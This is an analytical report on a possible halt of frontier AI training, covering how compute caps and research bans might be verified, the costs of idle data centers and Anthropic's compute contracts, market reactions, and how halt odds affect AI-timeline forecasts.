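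Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. The number of places to check also rises as sites get smaller. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers exceed 10 MW, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

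Efficiency gains therefore restrict how long a training limit can work if it relies on finding hidden sites. A run that needs 500,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 after a 50-fold efficiency gain, which would take 3.6 years at 3x a year, 2.2 years at 6x and just under a year at 60x. Better chips would make the limit fail sooner, as would methods for training across many small sites or on consumer hardware.

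Counting chips thoroughly at the start and then tracking every new one could push the date back. The initial count might give an agreement more time than better satellites would later. But enforcement would still become more expensive as more people gained the means to break the rules.

### Restricting research

The other way to gain time is to slow the efficiency gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on some AI research, but leaves open which research to ban.

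He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family. Inside declared companies, AI tools could search the records and pass only suspected violations to human inspectors, which would protect trade secrets.

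MIRI's draft treaty would require large training runs to be reviewed for unfamiliar methods. This review could also stop a secret group that invented a better algorithm on a few chips but needed a large, monitored cluster to benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable methods help mainly at scale. If so, the review would target those methods. It would not help against a method that made a small hidden cluster more useful.

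A ban could work partly by discouraging people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut this research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a 90% cut would reduce a 6x yearly gain to 1.2x, and a capped run would need 26 years to catch up instead of 2.6. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI could do some of the work of those who left.

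### Feasibility and scientific freedom

Automated research is the biggest threat to such a ban. Whistleblowers and interviews are useful only while a project needs people who might talk. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would give up coding, one of AI's most useful skills, and it would come too late if models that can do the research already existed when the halt began.

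If most progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms alone would not stop most of it. To restrict data too, inspectors would have to confirm which data a company had used and decide whether it counted as a forbidden improvement. Scher says the methods for checking which data was used need more research, and that the rules would be hard to write.

The restrictions could also seriously harm science. Scher's list includes advance registration of research plans, official review before publication, monitoring software on researchers' devices, and workplaces that ban personal phones. The United States already keeps nuclear weapon designs secret by default and can block the publication of sensitive patents. But machine-learning methods have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs, and computer scientists often share their code publicly as they work. Scher acknowledges that governments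 could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents.

Some measures are much less intrusive. Whistleblower channels need no routine surveillance, and Scher expects monitoring AI systems to raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Governments could start with these two measures, but neither would reliably expose a few loyal researchers using eight undeclared chips.

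## Idle data centers and money already spent

A halt on frontier training would leave the leading companies with far more computing power than they could use for the research still allowed. They have already paid for part of that capacity and signed long contracts for much of the rest. They and their lenders therefore have reasons to resist a halt and to want any halt to end quickly.

### Spending, debt and fixed contracts

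Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Only part of this spending depends on frontier training, because the companies also run cloud services, search engines and social networks.

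The four companies' operations bring in barely enough cash to cover their capital spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) puts their capital spending in the first nine months of the year at $496.7 billion and their operating cash flow at $498 billion. A year earlier, operating cash flow exceeded capital spending by $144 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them $163 billion short of cash.

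Smaller cloud companies are more exposed. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, expected to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026).

Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. Its November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some payments run until 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the latest quarterly rate, which was $17 billion in the third quarter (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

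Earlier totals were much lower, at $518 billion in September and up to $807 billion in October. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that those two figures cover different things, so the increase does not measure new orders. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic told investors that it either could not cancel about 80% of the September total or would owe it regardless of use.

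The table lists Anthropic's largest contracts with a stated amount, based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
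| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |

If a government ordered a halt, only the SpaceXAI contract would clearly let Anthropic leave. A law imposing the halt could suspend payments under the other contracts, but the suppliers would then bear the loss.

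OpenAI's obligations are less clear because it has not published a prospectus. In October 2025 Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion for some 30 gigawatts of capacity, though the plans may have changed since. OpenAI expects partners to share some of the cost. CNA describes Stargate, OpenAI's best-known project, as a $500 billion plan split among OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

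### Which costs should count

Money already spent is a bad reason to keep training. A company that has paid $24 billion for chips cannot get the money back by training another model. A rational owner would ignore the purchase price and consider only what the chips can still earn. But executives who would have to explain a write-off to shareholders may still fight a halt.

Contracts that run into the future are different because payments continue during a halt. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and to pay the difference if it uses less. Anthropic owes this minimum whether or not it trains, so the contract does not make training more valuable. But a halt saves no rent, and Anthropic still needs cash every month to pay for chips it may not be using. Debt works the same way. These payments limit how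 long a company can survive a halt that reduces its income.

Chips also lose value while they sit idle. Large cloud companies usually depreciate servers over five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two or three years was more realistic. Much of the loss comes from competition with newer chips rather than from wear. A halt that also stopped the production of better chips would therefore slow the loss, provided customers still wanted to use the existing ones.

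### One gigawatt for one month

The cost of an idle data center can be estimated using a one-gigawatt site as an example. Such a site could run about 770,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost $24 billion. The example assumes another $12 billion for buildings, power equipment and networks, and electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour. Interest is 9%, the standard rate on notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to cover lease payments.

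| Cost | Basis | Per year | Per idle month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $24 billion over five years | $4.8 billion | $400 million |
| Buildings and other equipment | $12 billion over 20 years | $0.6 billion | $50 million |
| Interest | 9% on $36 billion | $3.2 billion | $270 million |
| Electricity | 8.8 million megawatt-hours | $0.6 billion | Close to zero |
| Total | | $9.2 billion | $720 million |

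Turning the site off saves only about 7% of its cost. Of the $720 million lost each month, the owner must pay $270 million in cash for interest. The other $450 million is the declining value of assets the owner has already bought, and it is a real loss only to the extent that those assets would have earned that much.

The total depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years, an idle month costs almost $1 billion. On the original five-year schedule, a company that can borrow at 5% would lose $600 million a month. Newer chips cost more per gigawatt. Altman's figures imply about $47 billion per gigawatt instead of $36 billion, although his total may include operating costs.

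### How much would stand idle

Anthropic's accounts give the best recent evidence on how a frontier company divides its computing power. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to serving free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

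The split at OpenAI seems to have been similar two years earlier. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving users. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, and a much smaller share went to the final training runs of released models.

A ban on large training runs alone might idle only a fraction of Anthropic's 66%, because staff could still run smaller experiments and use Claude for their work. A halt on all improvement of frontier models would idle nearly all of it, and companies would need customers to use that capacity.

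Customers would have to use about three times as much computing as they did in the first half of 2026. The table shows what happens if they use less, with the cost for a one-gigawatt site divided in the same way.

| Customer use compared with early 2026 | Share of computing idle | Cost of idle capacity per month |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | $480 million |
| 1.5 times | 49% | $360 million |
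| 2 times | 33% | $230 million |
| 3 times | 0% | None |

Anthropic's spending on customer use could plausibly triple, but probably not at once. It grew about 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate it would triple in roughly 13 months. Demand could grow faster. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", which suggests that it turned some business away. A company selling shares has an interest in describing demand as strong, but each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying users did bring in almost $7 of revenue.

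That margin leaves a lot of room to cut prices. Once a company has paid for a chip, selling its time for anything above the cost of electricity is better than turning it off. In a halt, companies would therefore probably sell the freed capacity cheaply, and less of it would sit idle than the table suggests. But they might earn very little, especially if every developer cut prices at the same time. More efficient models would also need fewer chips for the same work. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40%.

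The chips on order are a much bigger problem than those already running. In early 2026, Anthropic's paying and free users were consuming about $6 billion of computing a year. If the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 all buys computing at similar prices, users would have to consume almost 12 times as much to fill it. Anthropic could not reasonably count on demand growing that much within a year, so a broad halt that began in late 2026 would probably leave a lot of new capacity idle or nearly worthless to the company for some time.

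### Making all computing serve customers

Under the broad pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, companies would reserve all computing power for outside customers and leave idle whatever those customers did not use. This would block training while letting companies keep earning money.

An auditor would still have to confirm that the customers were real. A company could pay an outside firm to run its models on millions of programming problems and send back the best answers to train on later. It could also save its ordinary customers' conversations for later training. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors have access similar to a privileged employee's.

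The rule does not guarantee enough customers. An international pause that began without preparation might not even let companies try to find them, because the United States and China could not yet check what each other's chips were doing. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might then have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. Those would include chips that customers wanted to use.

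Spare capacity also makes the end of a halt more dangerous. If an agreement collapsed, companies could move all their spare capacity back to training at once, and AI could advance very quickly. The longer new chips kept arriving during the halt, the larger this jump would be. Limits on chip production would reduce both the danger and the financial pressure to resume, but they would hurt chip makers most.

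### Who would gain or lose

Chip makers would be the first to lose business. Existing chips could meet the growth in demand for inference for a while, so customers would have little reason to order more. Nvidia and its competitors would still sell some chips for inference, and inference-only designs could eventually open a new market.

Cloud companies have more protection. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes Veni Dhir, a venture investor, calling infrastructure suppliers "the biggest guaranteed winners" of the boom. Amazon and Google would collect Anthropic's minimum payments during a halt and could postpone some of their own construction. But both also own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose an investment and a customer if a halt ruined the company. SpaceXAI has the weakest position, because Anthropic could cancel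 a contract worth about $3.1 billion a month on 90 days' notice.

Lenders depend on the resale value of chips. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Broadcom guarantees part of the financing. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

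A halt would test such a guarantee hardest, because many owners could be selling chips at once, with few buyers. The equipment in this deal also includes Google's specialized TPUs, which a rating-agency analyst considers harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, says in UA.News that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom already backs $29 billion in debt for a similar company that leases Google chips to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

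AI companies could probably afford a short halt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after the costs of serving customers, paying sales partners and marketing. That would have covered its $5.9 billion research computing bill even if all those chips had been idle. A long halt would be much harder to survive. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at $70.7 billion a year. The share sale in November added tens of billions more. But Anthropic must also pay salaries, later payments may be larger, and banks could withdraw credit if the company's prospects worsened.

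Revenue is the main uncertainty. If all developers stopped together, customers could not leave for a better model, so Anthropic might keep most of its sales. Growth could still slow without new products to attract customers. If it slowed enough that the company missed certain revenue conditions, the interest on its notes to Broadcom would rise from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom would be allowed to convert them into shares at 15% below the market price.

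Customers would get cheaper access to existing models, at least until weaker providers failed, but they would miss out on the better models that companies would otherwise have trained.

### How investors have reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei described the delay to its next training run, according to WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI added the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Shares were up only about 7% in the morning, so more than half the gain came later in the day. Investors who had read the October prospectus also already knew about a delay.

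The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. It added roughly $190 billion to Anthropic's value, based on the share count in the prospectus, and a six-week delay could hardly be worth that much to shareholders. At most, the price shows that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, and even that is uncertain, because index buying could have hidden a modest fall.

It is unclear how investors reacted to OpenAI's pauses in August and September. The company has no publicly traded shares, so any reaction would have to show up in its suppliers' share prices, which many other events also affected.

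The clearest market reaction to talk of slowing down came on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's original essay. Nvidia fell 3.15%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Mint's *US market crash* reports larger drops at the day's low, including 6.5% for AMD and 9.5% for Marvell, though some chip stocks later recovered. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) sees investors starting to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

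That reading makes sense, but one day of trading can't confirm it. Amazon, one of the largest spenders, was down more than 2% at one point. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, and Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

Doubts about OpenAI's revenue seem to have hit suppliers harder. On December 4, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target. That morning, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell 7% to 8% and CoreWeave fell 11% (NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*). Nvidia was also reported that day to be at risk of delaying a quarterly filing (Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026)). But Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave had also fallen in early October, when OpenAI's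 revenue proved lower than the press had reported (UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*).

Investors apparently care a lot about whether AI companies can pay for the chips they have ordered. A brief halt that left revenue intact might not worry them much. A halt long enough to threaten those payments could cause a much larger fall in share prices than the calls for pacing did.

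### The price of stopping and the price of going on

A government that ordered a halt would be held responsible for the losses. AI stocks helped push the US market to several records in 2026, so a sharp fall in their prices would affect many people who have never used a frontier model. Companies, their lenders and their suppliers would all have a financial reason to lobby for an early restart. Their case would get stronger each month if contracted chips kept arriving faster than customers could use them.

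Yet training is also the main reason Anthropic loses money. Tom's Hardware finds that the company now earns more from serving customers than it spends on serving them, and that research and development causes most of its operating loss. Each company keeps paying for the next model partly because its rivals do. A company that stopped alone would risk its place in the market, but a joint halt would free all of them from the expense.

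Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X, similarly argued in September that slower progress would help companies start making money from what they have already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). His argument assumes that spending on chips and power continues and that more customers keep adopting AI. It supports a slowdown better than a complete stop.

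How much a halt could save depends on when it starts. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. It has since signed about $245 billion in new minimum payments, including leases. A halt cannot recover that money, but it could let companies avoid orders they have not yet placed, including much of the trillion dollars that Bank of America expects in 2027. Anthropic could also save about $37 billion a year, at the full monthly rate, by dropping the SpaceXAI contract, but a six-week pause would end before the contract's notice period did.

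## How a possible halt enters forecasts of AI progress

Published forecasts of advanced AI treat a halt in one of two ways. A conditional forecast gives the date on which a milestone would arrive if nobody slowed down on purpose. An all-things-considered forecast gives the date the forecaster really expects, after allowing for regulation, war, a pause or anything else that could get in the way. If *h* is the chance of a halt, the two are related as follows:

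P(by a date) = (1 − *h*) × P(by that date without a halt) + *h* × P(by that date with a halt)

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody halts, and a halt would certainly delay it to a later year. A 10% chance of a halt lowers the overall chance of a 2027 arrival to 54%, and a 40% chance lowers it to 36%. The milestone is therefore still more likely than not to arrive in 2027 if the chance of a halt is small, but not if it is large.

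### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project described the dates in its August 2026 forecast as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". In that forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their dates had barely changed.

Three months later, the dates had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A SAR is an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate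 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

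The August and November conditions differ slightly. Anthropic's six-week delay breaks the August condition, because the company could have started its run sooner, but it is probably too short to count as a "substantial" slowdown under the November one. A collapse in AI investment could also keep companies from going as fast as technically feasible, but it would not be deliberate, so the November forecast has to allow for a collapse, while the August forecast arguably does not.

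The term "all-things-considered" can also mislead. Lifland and colleagues link their 2027 prediction to a section with that label, although the prediction assumes no slowdown. They apparently mean a judgment that weighs all their models and evidence. Those models extrapolate technical trends, such as how much AI speeds up researchers, and none of them accounts for politics. The models' median dates for a SAR range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

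Other forecasts from the same month also leave out a halt. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said that if people did "nothing to slow down", he would be surprised, though not shocked, if none existed by the end of 2028. He separately noted that pacing or a pause would lengthen these timelines.

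Lifland and colleagues have a good reason to leave a possible pause out of their dates, because they use those dates to argue for an urgent pause. If the dates had already allowed for the pause they hoped to provoke, readers would have seen less danger and less reason to pause. But a reader who wants to know when a SAR will actually arrive has to estimate the odds of a halt separately.

### Forecasts that allow for a halt

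In December 2025, Ren and Khoja gave odds on dozens of milestones in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They described these as generally all-things-considered, meaning that they had tried to allow for political regulation, a backlash against AI or a global conflict that blocked its development. Both worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Khoja later co-wrote the proposal for whole-lab inspection.

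The forecasters gave no separate odds of a halt, but their other figures limit what those odds could be. For example, they put a 75% chance on AI running a $100 billion company without human labor by the end of 2035. Their odds of a halt long enough to prevent this could therefore be at most 25%, and were presumably much lower, because the 25% also covers technical failure and anything else that could prevent it. The figure does not limit the odds of a two-year halt, because AI could still reach the milestone in time.

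Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028, but only a 45% chance that AI or automation would be among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election. Neither figure shows how much they allowed for a halt. They made these forecasts before the break-ins and company pauses of 2026.

Forecasting platforms and surveys, such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, usually ask for an unconditional date, so forecasters should allow for a halt unless the question rules one out. But the published median doesn't show how much they allowed for one. For example, the 332 forecasters on one Metaculus question expected superintelligence about 32 months after the first weak form of AGI. They may have thought the remaining technical problems were hard, expected governments to step in, or both.

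A long tail of late dates is just as ambiguous, because it can appear even if the chance of a halt is zero. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its own forecasts stretch far into the future partly because it expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly later on.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by slowing down alone, and that an international agreement could gain years, "potentially decades". These estimates describe what is achievable and don't include the probability that it will happen. The same is true of Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

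### The average delay

The formula for expected delay also gives a rough idea of how far a possible halt should move a forecast date. For this purpose, it multiplies the chance of a halt before the milestone by the halt's length and the share of progress it stops.

For example, a 24-month halt that stops 60% of progress would delay the milestone by 14.4 months. The average delay is 1.4 months if the halt has a 10% chance of happening and 5.8 months if it has a 40% chance.

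Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of their product. If researchers and their AI tools carried on as before, a halt would have to remove 84% of the computing power for experiments to slow the improvement of methods by 60%. Cotra also estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In her model, removing only those tools would slow the improvement of methods by 68%, as much as removing 90% of the computing power. A halt that covers training but lets researchers keep their AI tools could therefore allow much of this progress to continue.

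The average also doesn't show how a halt changes the range of likely dates. Suppose that without a halt the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in 2027 or 2028. The table shows the resulting dates if a halt is equally likely regardless of when the milestone would otherwise have arrived. It also includes a ten-year halt, which at the same 60% probability would delay the milestone by six years on average.

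| Chance of a halt | Length | Average delay | Median date | Chance the milestone comes after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | None | End of 2027 | 0% |
| 10% | 2 years | 1.4 months | February 2028 | 6% |
| 40% | 2 years | 5.8 months | June 2028 | 24% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7.2 months | February 2028 | 10% |
| 40% | 10 years | 28.8 months | End of August 2028 | 40% |

The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. If a halt has a 10% chance, the other 90% of outcomes stay where they were, and the median moves only to the date by which the milestone has arrived in enough of them to make up half of the total. That shift is about six weeks whether the halt lasts two years or ten, but the length of the halt does affect the average and the late tail.

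Once a long halt becomes more likely than not, the median jumps. Raising the chance of a ten-year halt from 49% to 51% moves the median from December 2028 to January 2033, although the average delay grows by only 1.4 months. Someone who quotes only a median can therefore seem to ignore halts almost entirely, then seem to change their mind completely after a tiny shift in opinion. In *AI #194*, TheZvi tells readers not to treat forecasts as assurances, because even with good forecasts, events arrive later than the median half the time.

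### What the formula leaves out

The politics that make a halt possible also help it last, so its chance and length are linked. A forecaster might see two equally likely futures. In one, Washington and Beijing cooperate, and there is an 18% chance of a 36-month halt. In the other, they do not cooperate, and there is a 2% chance of a 12-month halt. The average chance is 10% and the average length 24 months, as before. But calculating the delay separately for each future and then averaging gives 2.0 months instead of 1.4.

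A halt also becomes more likely as the danger becomes more visible. After the METR report, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to TheZvi. In August, staff at the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, partly because they disagreed about how soon AI would fully automate coding. If fast progress causes halts, most will happen in futures where the milestone was close. In the example above, if the 10% chance of a two-year halt fell entirely on futures where the milestone was due in 2027, the median would move by 2.4 months instead of 1.3.

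On the other hand, slow progress leaves more time for a halt. If the same 10% fell entirely on futures in which the milestone was due in 2028, the median would not move. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Alarm about AI may also prompt less action than advocates expect. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

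The delay also depends on how close the milestone is when the halt begins. If it is only six months of normal progress away at the start of a two-year halt, and progress continues at 40% of its normal rate, developers reach it after 15 months, while the halt is still in force. The delay is then 9 months instead of 14.4. A leaky two-year halt may therefore not postpone a SAR expected in 2027 by more than a year.

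Progress may also be faster than normal after a halt, as companies return idle chips to training and try the ideas they have saved up. This shortens the delay most for distant milestones. If a milestone is 36 months away when a 24-month halt begins, 26.4 months of normal progress remain when it ends. At twice the normal speed, developers would reach the milestone in another 13.2 months, so the halt would have delayed it by only 1.2 months. For a milestone 12 months away, the delay would be 13.2 months. Progress might not stay twice as fast for a whole year, so 1.2 months is close to a worst case for a halt's supporters. The formula, by contrast, assumes no catch-up.

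### Same odds, different dates

Two forecasters who both give a 10% chance of a halt can still disagree by years about when AI will reach a milestone, most often because they disagree about technical progress. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 within a few months. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An average delay of 1.4 months from a possible halt is tiny by comparison, which helps explain why forecasters spend much more effort on technical trends than on politics. A serious chance of a ten-year halt would deserve as much attention as technical trends.

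Two forecasters who give the same 10% can also hold very different views of politics. A forecaster who in November 2026 expected a SAR in September 2027 left about ten months for a halt to happen first, so 10% implied a chance of about 1% a month. For someone who expected a SAR in mid-2030, it implied about a quarter of that. The forecaster with the earlier date thinks governments or companies are much closer to stopping.

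Forecasters may also have different milestones in mind, and a slowdown does not delay every milestone equally. The AI Futures Project finds that a fixed limit on computing power for research causes most of its delay at relatively low capability levels. A rule that keeps companies from using recent models for research has more effect later, when those models do more of the research. Two people who both give Congress a 10% chance of passing such a rule could therefore be right to adjust their forecasts differently, with one leaving a forecast for automated coding almost unchanged and the other adding months to a forecast for superintelligence.

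Forecasters may also disagree about how long a halt would last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei puts much less emphasis on international coordination, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. Neither predicts that his preferred slowdown will happen. But a forecaster who thinks governments would halt until the problem was solved should add a much longer delay to their average date if they share Lifland's view of how long that would take.

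A forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown may be hard to judge even after its date has passed. If such a slowdown occurs, the forecast is void, much as Metaculus annuls a conditional question whose condition is not met. But Lifland and colleagues do not say in their headline forecast how large a slowdown must be to count as substantial. If no SAR exists at the end of 2027, a critic could call the forecast wrong, and a defender could argue that the company pauses voided it. The dispute would be easier to settle if forecasters published a date without a halt, a date with one, and the probability of a halt.
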